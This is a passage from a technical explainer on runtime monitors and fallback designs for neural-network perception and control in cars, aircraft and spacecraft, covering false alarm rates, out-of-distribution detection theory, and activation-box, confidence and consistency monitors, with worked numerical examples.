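For the eight-layer network, on which the advance check was inconclusive, the number of runs with an alarm rose from five to 164 over the same range. Checking took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every network, well within the 100 milliseconds between control decisions.

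A longer look-ahead finds more defects because it covers more states, including many the satellite will never reach. An alarm means the certificate fails at some state the satellite could reach, even if no collision is approaching. Henzinger and colleagues do not report how many alarms came before real danger, so the results give neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate for unsafe behaviour. The timing figures are averages, but the proof requires every check to finish on time. The team warns that checks can take longer near the boundary, so the fallback may come too late.

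### When there is no safe fallback

An aeroplane in flight can't respond to an alarm by stopping, as a car or a taxiing aircraft can. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks for vehicles that have to keep moving, such as circling in a clear area or, for a spacecraft, entering an orbit that stays away from other objects. A vehicle that stops may also be in danger, for example in the fast lane of a motorway. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) suggests alternatives to an emergency stop, such as switching to a simpler backup controller or continuing at a lower speed with more distance to the car in front.

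The choice of response is harder for SMIRK. After an alarm, it should cancel the braking for a ghost object but brake for a real pedestrian. Neither response is safe in both cases, and the monitor can't establish whether the pedestrian is real. Simplex works for the car and the obstacle because braking to a stop is acceptable even when the alarm is false.

F3269 forbids operation wherever no fallback exists. That is a strict rule for a car or drone that meets a situation with no fallback halfway through a journey. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists how to design systems that degrade gracefully after a failure as an open question.

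### Giving control back

After a recovery, the system has to decide when the learned controller may take over again. If it returns control as soon as the car is back outside the threshold, a faulty controller may accelerate towards the obstacle again, and the car will alternate between accelerating and braking. Engineers call this chattering, and Hobbs and colleagues note that it can wear out equipment and make passengers uncomfortable.

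One remedy is a second threshold, so that the fallback might take over at the stopping distance but return control only when the car has another 20 metres to spare. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to investigate and reset them. This makes sense when the fault is likely to persist, but it means a single false alarm can end a mission. Cofer's taxiing system has another monitor that checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and uses it to help decide when the network may resume. A mistake in this decision is less dangerous than one in the original decision to intervene, because the position monitors are still running.

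### Handing over to a person

F3269 allows a human to act as the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with an automatic fallback and the pilot as a second fallback. Test programmes often rely on people too. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes plans for a safety pilot who can take over at any time from a neural network flying one aircraft in formation with another. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of unmanned aircraft in which the response to a hazard could be automatic or go through a pilot.

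The alarm must come much earlier if the fallback is a human. If a driver takes five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car travels 100 metres at 20 metres per second before it starts to slow, so the threshold rises from 50 metres to 140. Alarms that early are more often false, and drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is often false. The person may also be unable to respond, like the student pilot in 2016, who was unconscious when the cockpit warnings sounded.

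## Why is a live prediction harder to judge than a test?

SMIRK's offline test could count 210 missed pedestrians because the simulator had recorded where every pedestrian was. No such record exists on a real road, so a monitor has to judge each prediction without a right answer to compare it with.

### The missing answer

Conventional monitors rarely face this problem because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, they can often read the system's state directly and use that reading as the ground truth. For example, a monitor can check whether a speed limit is being obeyed by reading the speed. But to check a pedestrian detector in the same way, it would have to determine whether a pedestrian is there, which is the detector's own job.

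If a detector answers only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", a monitor that flags every wrong answer and raises no false alarms is at least as hard to build as a perfect detector. Engineers could keep the detector's answer when the monitor is silent and reverse it when the monitor raises an alarm, and the combination would never be wrong.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a related result for images that an attacker has slightly altered to fool a classifier. The proof starts with a classifier that labels the original image correctly and, for any alteration up to some size ε, either answers correctly or refuses to answer. From this, Tramèr builds a second classifier that answers correctly for every alteration up to ε/2 and never refuses. When the first classifier refuses an image, the second searches all images within ε/2 of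 it for one that the first accepts, and returns that answer. The search always succeeds because the original lies within ε/2 of the altered image. The answer is correct because every image searched lies within ε of the original.

The search would take far too long in practice, so refusing may still need much less computing than answering. But the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing does. Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published methods for detecting altered images. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed, and later attacks defeated many of these methods. The theorem concerns deliberate attacks, though, and a monitor for ordinary mistakes can be useful if it is right most of the time.

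Looking at thousands of images together does not supply the missing answers either. In an invented example, engineers test a detector on 1,000 labelled images, half of which show a pedestrian. It finds 400 of the 500 pedestrians and reports 50 that do not exist, so it makes 150 mistakes and reports a pedestrian in 450 images. In the next 1,000 images, which come from the road and have no labels, it reports only 240 pedestrians. Here are three explanations:

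| What has changed | Mistakes in 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians are rarer, but the detector finds the same share of them and raises false reports at the same rate | 120 |
| The detector's reports, and its silences, are each right as often as in the test | about 165 |
| Many pedestrians now wear clothes that the detector cannot recognise | unknown, possibly hundreds |

The 240 reports are consistent with all three. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is general (*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, 2022). Even with complete knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the new inputs, nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on those inputs without assuming something about how the data have changed. Their method estimated accuracy two to four times more precisely than earlier ones on standard benchmarks, but they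 stress that it must fail for some kinds of shift.

### When checking is easier than predicting

A check can be easier than a prediction if it answers a simpler question. According to *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), a car can avoid a collision using only the obstacle's distance, within a known margin of error, and a line on the road that the car must not cross. The obstacle's class and full dimensions help the car drive well but aren't needed to stop in time.

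In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built a monitor on this idea. It uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that compares neighbouring laser points. If the line between two points rises more steeply than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the surface as an obstacle. If it finds an obstacle in the car's path that the learned detector missed, the car brakes.

Because the algorithm is simple geometry, the team could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. In the cases they analysed, half a metre was always enough within the lidar's range of 75 metres. From the detection range they derived a safe speed. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *a* the deceleration and *L* the longest delay before braking, the limit is

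$$v_{\text{safe}}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL.$$

A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay can stop within a range of 75 metres from speeds of up to 25 metres per second, or 90 kilometres per hour. If fog cuts the range to 30 metres, the maximum speed drops to 15 metres per second.

The team tried the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The recordings contained 7,565 cases in which a labelled object posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed that the algorithm had detected the object in 7,402 of them, and the team inspected the other 163 by eye. The algorithm had not missed the object in any of these. In 153 the label was too large or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. The algorithm processes a scan of about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one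 processor core.

This is good evidence that some checks are much easier than the predictions they verify, but the guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, and it sets no limit on false alarms. The monitor also can't tell a pedestrian from a parked car. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, consider an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow down slightly for moving vehicles. A laser can't make that distinction, and stopping for every object would make the car nearly useless. A follow-up to the lidar monitor by largely the same team, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the earlier design can greatly reduce performance even when the learned detector is working properly.

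### "Detect every pedestrian" is not a rule about pixels

If the monitor does have to know what the object is, it needs a specification of what counts as a pedestrian. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, show the difficulty with a car that must stop at a red light. They write the requirement in temporal logic:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(x=\text{red}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{\le 3\,\text{s}}\;\text{velocity}=0\bigr).$$

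Here *x* is the camera image, and "*x* = red" means that the image really shows a red light. The braking system receives the network's output rather than this fact, so its rule has "Class = red" in place of "*x* = red". If the network classifies a red light as green and the car drives on, the car breaks the first rule but obeys the second, which is the only one a monitor can evaluate.

Engineers cannot replace "*x* = red" with a formula over pixels. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. Nobody knows how to write down which combinations show a red light or a pedestrian, which is why engineers trained a network.

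*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes three attempts to write temporal-logic rules for systems with learned perception. One, for an unmanned aircraft, uses conditions such as "horizontal distance to the intruder is above 250" and does not account for the perception system getting the distance wrong. Another has a condition that is true when an object really is a pedestrian, which a monitor on the road cannot evaluate. The third refers explicitly to the detector's outputs, such as an object's reported class, probability and position. A monitor can check a rule like this, for example that a reported car should not vanish from one image to the next, but a detector that never reports the car also satisfies that rule.

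The same gap undermines proofs about the rest of the system. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that a controller proved safe with perfect perception is no longer guaranteed to be safe when a neural network supplies the perception.

Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a partial solution. They group training inputs that lie close together and have the same label, then use a solver to prove that the network gives that label everywhere in the region around the group. In operation, a monitor raises an alarm when an input falls outside the proven regions. They found 177 regions for a network that advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. The proofs ruled out all wrong advice in 125 of them and particular wrong advice in the other 52. But that network has only five inputs, and Bensalem and colleagues report that methods with strict guarantees do not scale to modern networks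 with millions of neurons.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures instead of words to define conditions. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes get similar numbers. An engineer supplies reference images, and a condition holds if the current image's embedding is close enough to that of a reference image. In one example, the reference images show a robot gripper that is not holding an object, and the rule requires the scene to stay that way. Over four steps, the distance to the nearest reference image rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the monitor reports a violation at the fourth step, when the gripper has closed on the object.

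This means engineers don't have to define "holding" in a formula or train a separate detector for it, but the monitor now depends on another learned network. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nearby embeddings do not always correspond to the distinction the engineer had in mind. They set the threshold with a statistical method whose guarantee applies only if the data in operation come from the same distribution as the calibration data. That assumption fails when a car meets something new.

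### Shared blind spots

A second learned component can catch the first one's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. If a detector makes a dangerous mistake in one image out of 10,000 and a monitor catches 95% of these mistakes, one image in 200,000 has a dangerous mistake that goes unnoticed. But suppose a fifth of the mistakes on the road involve children in dark coats, who appear in neither component's training images, and the monitor catches none of those. It then misses 24% of all the mistakes, which is one missed mistake in about 42,000 images, even though it still catches 95% of the others.

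The detector's own confidence is the simplest monitor and the most exposed to this problem. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothes. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 0.95 confidence.

Training a separate monitor helps only partly. Ferreira and colleagues note that two networks trained on the same images may still learn different features, which gives the monitor some independence from the detector. But the monitor may then reject images the detector handles well and accept images the detector gets wrong. A monitor that uses a different sensor, such as lidar alongside a camera, is more likely to fail at different times from the detector.

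Designers of safety systems therefore usually keep learned outputs out of the monitor. In the 2026 follow-up to the lidar monitor, Bansal and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary. They draw the car's software as a graph whose arrows show how information, and with it faults, can pass from one function to another. Lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's outputs, so a fault in one cannot pass directly to the other. For this reason, the team lets the obstacle monitor use the learned lane boundaries to help determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane. However, lane and obstacle detection may read the same sensors, so fog could still cause errors in both at once.

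Correlation also affects what a guarantee has to cover. Bensalem and colleagues distinguish a statement about the model, such as "it fails on at most one input in 10,000", from a statement about the current input. The first is enough if the detector's failures are independent of failures elsewhere in the system. But if fog both hides the pedestrian and makes the road slippery, a failure rate averaged over all weather is too optimistic, and engineers need a statement about the current image.

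### Can a monitor learn to recognise what it has never seen?

Many learned monitors check whether an input resembles the training data rather than judging the prediction itself. Ferreira and colleagues object that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. Such a monitor also has to learn the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, ask when this is possible. Let *D* be a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and let *R<sub>D</sub>*(*h*) be the average error of a detection rule *h* on that mixture. A learning algorithm *A* receives *n* familiar examples, *S*, and returns a rule. Detection is learnable if

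$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[R_D(A(S))-\inf_h R_D(h)\Bigr]\le\varepsilon(n),\qquad \varepsilon(n)\to0,$$

for every mixture *D* under consideration. In words, with enough examples the algorithm gets as close as one likes to the best available rule. The difficulty lies in "every mixture", because a single algorithm has to cope with all the unfamiliar inputs that might turn up.

Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if the mixtures are unrestricted. The main obstacle is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the same image could be either, the best decision depends on how often it occurs in each group, and the training data provide only one of those frequencies. Some of the impossibility results hold even without overlap. For rules based on ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital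 images meet that condition, but a carmaker could not use an algorithm that might have to see almost every possible image.

The team also found favourable cases, such as unfamiliar images that differ clearly from the training images in both content and style. They concluded that engineers should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach a somewhat more hopeful answer by separating two meanings of "learnable". In the stronger, uniform sense, engineers can say in advance how many examples will be enough, whatever the distributions turn out to be. In the weaker, non-uniform sense, the algorithm eventually has enough and stops, but the number depends on the unknown distribution. Their main results are as follows:

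| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Learnable in the stronger sense? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the probability density of one side is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
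| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (without dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the familiar inputs have a probability density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum size |

The first row disproves a conjecture from earlier work by Fang and colleagues. The second shows how a monitor can succeed. If unfamiliar inputs are always more than a distance τ from familiar ones, everything within τ of a training example must be familiar. The monitor accepts those inputs and raises an alarm for the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. But the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and images have many dimensions.

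Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because common benchmarks have properties that help them, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Such a gap is plausible in SMIRK's simulator, where the cones and cubes look very different from people. But an image of a child in a dark coat at dusk may look much like familiar images of an empty road. The theorems show that engineers can't count on a monitor to succeed on such an image without an assumption they can't check in advance, although they don't show that the monitor will fail.

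### Rare failures make most alarms false

A good component rarely fails, so a larger share of its monitor's alarms are false. A detector that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. If one in 10,000 is a dangerous error, it makes 3.6 dangerous errors an hour. A monitor that detects 95% of them catches about 3.4. If it also flags 1% of the other predictions, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

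In general, if *p* is the share of predictions that are dangerous errors, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}.$$

With the same monitor, the result depends heavily on the quality of the detector:

| Dangerous errors | Real alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 342 | 356 | 49% |
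| 1 in 10,000 | 3.4 | 360 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 360 | 0.01% |

A monitor that seems useful for a poor detector can therefore be intolerable for a good one. At 360 false alarms an hour, a car that brakes for each one would brake every ten seconds. For half the alarms in the middle row to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to about 0.01%.

These figures are counts of individual images, but a driver experiences errors as episodes that can span many images. Successive images are almost identical, so if the monitor is wrong about one, it will probably be wrong about the next. The 360 false alarms might come from 36 episodes of one second each, or from a single unusual lorry that stays in view for 36 seconds. The dangerous errors also come in runs, so there may be none for hours and then a dozen in a row. Grouping alarms into episodes makes the monitor less annoying,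 but it does not make the alarms more reliable if false and correct alarms cluster to the same degree.

Correlation also makes it less effective to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with probability 0.01³, or one in a million, and the car would react to a false alarm about once in 28 hours. But if a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%. About 290 images in every hour would then complete three false alarms in a row.

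A better way to cut false alarms is to ignore errors that are not dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues recommend using the hazard analysis of the whole system to work out when a wrong prediction is dangerous, for example only at certain speeds and distances. They describe this approach as largely unexplored for monitors of learned components. It could prevent many false alarms, since only 7,565 of the 98,224 labelled objects in the Waymo recordings, or about 8%, posed a risk of collision.

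Monitors are also hard to evaluate because dangerous errors are rare. If one image in 10,000 leads to a dangerous error, engineers need about a million labeled images to observe 100 of them. Failures from a test generator are easier to collect, but the monitor may detect a different proportion of them than of failures on the road.

### Too little time and limited access

Waiting for three alarms in a row takes 0.2 seconds at ten images a second, since two intervals separate the first image from the third. A car at 20 metres per second travels four metres in that time, so the car from the previous section, which needs 50 metres to stop, would have to begin checking at 54 metres. An offline test can use the whole recording, including what happened next.

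The monitor's own calculations add to the delay. One popular way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to run it many times on the same image, with different neurons switched off at random, and measure how much the outputs vary. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, ten runs one after another take 300, in which time three more images arrive and the car travels six metres. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, while the faster approximations either still need too much computation or are not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. Cheng and colleagues note that PerceMon, a tool that checks individual objects, slows down rapidly as the number of objects in an image grows, so it is slowest in crowded streets.

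Some monitors also need access to the inside of the network. Ferreira and colleagues explain that the values in its hidden layers can reveal a lot about how it has interpreted an image, but there are no firm guidelines on which layers to watch. A carmaker that buys a detector as a sealed product may not be able to read these values. Other designs require training the detector and its monitor together, so changing the monitor means retraining both. Engineers can avoid these difficulties by monitoring only the inputs, but this makes it harder to predict where a particular network will fail.

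### Where conventional monitors work unchanged

Not everyone agrees that learned components need a new kind of monitor. In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) argues that testing and symbolic analysis have to change for learned components, but that for runtime verification "adaptation to learning-based components is not needed". On this view, the main challenge is to run the monitor efficiently without disturbing the system, as it is for any other system that controls physical equipment.

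This is correct for any property that the monitor can evaluate from trustworthy measurements. A temporal-logic monitor works in the same way whether a programmer or a training procedure produced the behaviour. Testers had to replace statement coverage with new measures for neural networks, but a monitor for the braking rule needs no such change. The following examples show where this stops being true:

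| Property | What the monitor must know | Does a conventional monitor suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector answers within 100 milliseconds | The time | Yes |
| The car stays below 70 kilometres per hour | The measured speed | Yes |
| The car brakes when radar reports an obstacle within 30 metres | The radar reading and the state of the brake | Yes, if the radar is reliable |
| A reported pedestrian does not jump ten metres between two images | Two successive outputs | Yes, but consistent mistakes satisfy the rule |
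| The detector finds every pedestrian | Where the pedestrians really are | No |

The first three properties matter a great deal for safety, and engineers can monitor them with existing tools no matter how complicated the network is. But those tools cannot determine whether the last property holds.

Rueß recognises this difficulty when discussing uncertainty. A monitor might measure how far an input lies from the training data, but that distance is zero for every training input, including those the network gets wrong. Rueß adds that such systems need monitors that can reason under uncertainty and with a partial view of the system, a substantial change from a monitor that reads a speedometer. Part of the disagreement is about what "monitoring" covers. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies aircraft that land by camera, notes that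 monitoring methods come from separate research communities and that each covers only some of the risks.

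## How do monitors judge a prediction without the right answer?

Without the right answer, a monitor has to compare a prediction with something else. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists four options: another sensor, knowledge of how the world works, the component's earlier outputs, and the way the network reached its decision. The first three work for any perception software, but the last applies only to neural networks. Other monitors examine the input alone, forecast what the system will do next, or rely on statistics about past errors.

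Most of these methods compute a score from what they observe, with higher scores for more suspicious cases, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers choose the threshold from recorded data, for example so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. The other 5% cause false alarms, and that rate holds in operation only if the inputs resemble the recorded ones.

### Comparing the input with the training data

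An input monitor examines only the image, without using the detector's output. The simplest ones measure properties such as brightness or sensor noise and compare them with those of the training images. According to Ferreira and colleagues, such checks are good at detecting camera defects and changes in light or weather, and engineers have used them to find water drops in images from car cameras. They are poor at detecting subtler changes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images show only summer ones.

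A monitor that takes several measurements has to allow for how they vary together. Suppose it measures the brightness of the sky and of the road, each in standard deviations from the training average, and the two have a correlation of 0.9 because both are bright at noon and dark at dusk. An image with a bright sky (+2) and a dark road (−2) passes if the monitor checks each value separately against a limit of three. The Mahalanobis distance also takes the correlation *r* into account:

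$$d=\sqrt{\frac{z_1^2-2r\,z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-r^2}}.$$

It gives 8.9 for this image, perhaps because dirt covers the lower half of the lens, but only 2.1 for an image in which both values are +2. With the same limit of three, the monitor now raises an alarm for the first image and accepts the second.

Monitors can also apply this distance to values inside the network, with a separate average for each class. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works well only if the values for each class form an elliptical cloud of roughly the same shape, which deep networks do not always produce. A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids this assumption by storing the values for the training images and measuring the distance from a new image's values to the closest of them. However, it has to keep a large store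 of examples and search it for every new image.

Reconstruction offers another way to measure unfamiliarity. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train it only on ordinary images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. The score is often the average squared difference between the *n* original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

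$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2.$$

If a pixel's brightness is 0.80, reconstructing it as 0.75 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while reconstructing it as 0.30 adds 0.25. SMIRK's anomaly detector is a variant of this design.

The average can hide a large error in a small but important part of the image. If a child fills 1% of the image and every one of those pixels is off by 0.5, the score rises by 0.0025, as much as if the whole image were off by a barely visible 0.05. Checking only the area around a detection avoids this problem, but it works only if the detector has already found the child.

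### Comparing the network's activations with those in training

Activation monitors read the values of neurons inside the network while it processes an image. The idea is that an unusual decision should involve unusual values, even if the image looks ordinary.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records only whether each neuron in a layer near the output is on (above zero) or off. After training, the network processes the training images again, and the monitor stores the on-off patterns of the correctly classified images for each class. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern isn't among those stored for the predicted class.

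Exact matching would be too strict, because a layer of 40 neurons has more than a trillion possible patterns. The monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in up to γ neurons. With γ = 1, a monitor that has stored 001 also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The team increases γ step by step and checks the effect on labelled images. In a monitor for stop signs, exact matching raised an alarm for 33% of the images, and the network was wrong in only a tenth of those cases. With γ = 3, the monitor raised an alarm for 4.6% of the images, and the network was wrong in more than half of them.

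The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure whose look-up time grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so in larger layers the monitor checks only the neurons that most influence the decision. More recent monitors store the patterns as plain arrays and search them in parallel on a graphics processor.

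On-off patterns don't distinguish a neuron at 0.01 from one at 5. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses two bits per neuron to record which of four ranges its value falls in. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) record the smallest and largest value each neuron takes on the training data for each class. These limits form a box, and the monitor raises an alarm if the neuron values for a new input fall outside the box of the predicted class.

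In an invented example, the monitored layer has two neurons, and four correctly classified training images of pedestrians give the values (0.2, 0.6), (0.3, 0.9), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.8). The box for "pedestrian" therefore runs from 0.2 to 0.6 for the first neuron and from 0.6 to 0.9 for the second. In operation, the network labels four new images "pedestrian":

| What the image shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inside the box? | Result |
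|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in ordinary clothes | 0.35 | 0.75 | Yes | Correctly accepted |
| A traffic cone | 0.90 | 0.30 | No | Correct alarm |
| A pedestrian with an umbrella | 0.65 | 0.80 | No | False alarm |
| A poster of a person | 0.50 | 0.65 | Yes | Missed mistake |

The on-off monitor would accept all four images, because both neurons are on every time. The box monitor flags the cone but misses the poster. Henzinger and colleagues explain that values outside the box certainly differ from those in training, but values inside it may belong to a different class, because the box also covers points where no training image lies. The monitor never rejects an image from its training set, and false alarms such as the umbrella mean that it was built from too few examples.

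A monitor with a smaller box would miss fewer mistakes. Henzinger and colleagues sort the training values of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster, which leaves out the empty space between them. In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measure the reduction in area by dividing the single large box into equal cells. In their example with five points and 25 cells, two small boxes cover seven cells, or 28% of the original area. But if the clusters get too small, the boxes fit only the training images and the monitor rejects nearly everything else.

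Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the values from images that the network misclassified in training. Suppose it had mistaken two posters for pedestrians, with values (0.45, 0.62) and (0.55, 0.70). The new poster lies in both the box around these mistakes and the box for correct answers, so the monitor's verdict is "uncertain". A real pedestrian with similar values would get the same verdict. When many verdicts are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network does not separate the classes well at that layer.

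A plain box treats one value just outside its limit the same as one far outside it, or a dozen violations at once. Yahiaoui and colleagues count the limits an image violates in each of the class's boxes and use the lowest count. In the table, the umbrella scores 1 and the cone scores 2, so a monitor that allows one violation accepts the umbrella and still rejects the cone. The method also covers early layers, where each group of neurons scans the whole image for one feature. For each group, it records the lowest and highest response and the share of the image where the group is active, so a pedestrian on the left gives much the same numbers as one on the right.

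All these monitors check an image against the class the network predicted. If the network detects no pedestrian, the monitor would need a box for "no pedestrian" that encloses the values for everything else on a road, and the values for a missed child may well fall inside it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) deals with missed people more directly by training a monitor on examples in which the detector did or did not miss somebody. Because a detector's internal values can look normal even when it misses a person, the monitor also uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network trained on much broader data. The foundation model may recognise the person independently, but it also makes the monitor as hard to verify as the detector.

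### Confidence and disagreement

A classifier produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the raw score for class *i*, the confidence in that class is

$$\sigma_i=\frac{e^{x_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}},$$

where the "temperature" *T* is normally 1. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest confidence is too low. But the exponential function exaggerates differences between scores, so even images unlike any in training often get a confidence close to 1.

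A higher temperature reduces the exaggeration. Suppose a familiar image gets raw scores of 10, 1 and 0, and an unfamiliar one gets 6, 3 and 0. At *T* = 1, the highest confidences are 0.9998 and 0.95. At *T* = 3, they are 0.92 and 0.67, which leaves much more room between them for a threshold. When Cheng and colleagues raised the temperature to 3 for their digit classifier, a threshold of 0.6 filtered out many of the pictures of clothes. The ODIN method, which they describe, also alters each image slightly to raise its highest score, because that score tends to rise more for familiar images.

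Engineers can also calibrate a network so that its confidence matches how often it is right. If only 700 of 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct, they can lower the confidence of such predictions to 0.7. A monitor can then use it to estimate the risk of error. However, calibration is based on averages over one kind of labelled data. If the network later operates in fog and gets half of these predictions wrong, its confidence for them will still be 0.7.

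A monitor can also run several networks, called an ensemble, on the same image and use the spread of their confidences as its score. If five networks give "pedestrian" confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the average is 0.68, the same as if all five had given 0.68. Agreement on a middling value suggests that the image is ambiguous, for example because it is blurred, and more training data would not help much. Disagreement suggests that the training images were not enough to determine the answer.

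An ensemble needs several times as much computation as a single network, and it gives no warning when all its members make the same mistake. Ferreira and colleagues note that the members of a good ensemble must be independent as well as accurate, so engineers vary their architecture or training data.

A monitor can get variety with fewer resources by changing the image, for example by compressing it, and running the same detector again. If the detector no longer finds the pedestrian, its first answer was fragile. This check applies the metamorphic relation from test generation in operation instead of before release, and it also misses mistakes that the detector makes consistently. Researchers mostly use such checks against deliberate attacks.

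### Checking for contradictions

Consistency checks look for outputs that can't all be right. The most direct kind uses another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that compares a network's labelled map of the scene with lidar points, and another that runs a detector on images from two side-by-side cameras. If the detector finds a pedestrian in only one image, it has probably missed the pedestrian in the other. These checks work well for the position and shape of objects, but lidar is little help in identifying their class.

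With only one camera, a monitor can still compare successive images. Kang and colleagues use "model assertions", short rules written by engineers, one of which states that an object should not keep appearing and disappearing in a video. Let *p* stand for "the detector reports this pedestrian". In the temporal logic that conventional monitors use, a rule against vanishing for a single image is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl((p\wedge\mathbf{XX}\,p)\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,p\bigr),$$

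where ∧ means "and". If the reports in successive images are yes, yes, no, yes, the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth image, one image after the mistake. If they are yes, yes, no, no, no, it never raises an alarm, although the detector has lost the pedestrian altogether.

A stricter rule allows a pedestrian to disappear only by leaving the area in front of the car. Yang and Wang built a monitor that applies this rule by following objects over time and raising an alarm when a nearby pedestrian vanishes from the detector's output without leaving the area. It can react to the first image in which the pedestrian is missing, but a pedestrian who steps behind a parked van could trigger a false alarm unless the rule allows for hidden objects. Yang and Wang also found a gap in their first specification, which had concentrated on the confidence and consistency of detections.

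Ordinary temporal logic is awkward for checking object detections in video because its basic statements are fixed in advance, while the number of objects changes from image to image. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore developed a temporal logic for perception that can express how stable labels should be in a video. For instance, an engineer can require that every object labeled a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.8 must still be labeled a pedestrian, with a confidence of at least 0.5, in each of the next three images. To check this, the monitor has to match the bounding boxes in each image to those in the next, and a matching error can look like a detection error.

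Monitors can also learn what is plausible. In work by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Ferreira and colleagues, the monitor learns how large the boxes around objects usually are in each part of the image and how labels usually change over time. A "pedestrian" near the horizon with a box as tall as the image would break the first pattern. Like any rule about the detector's outputs, these patterns can't catch a child the detector never reports, because there is no box or label to check.

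### Forecasting danger instead of judging predictions

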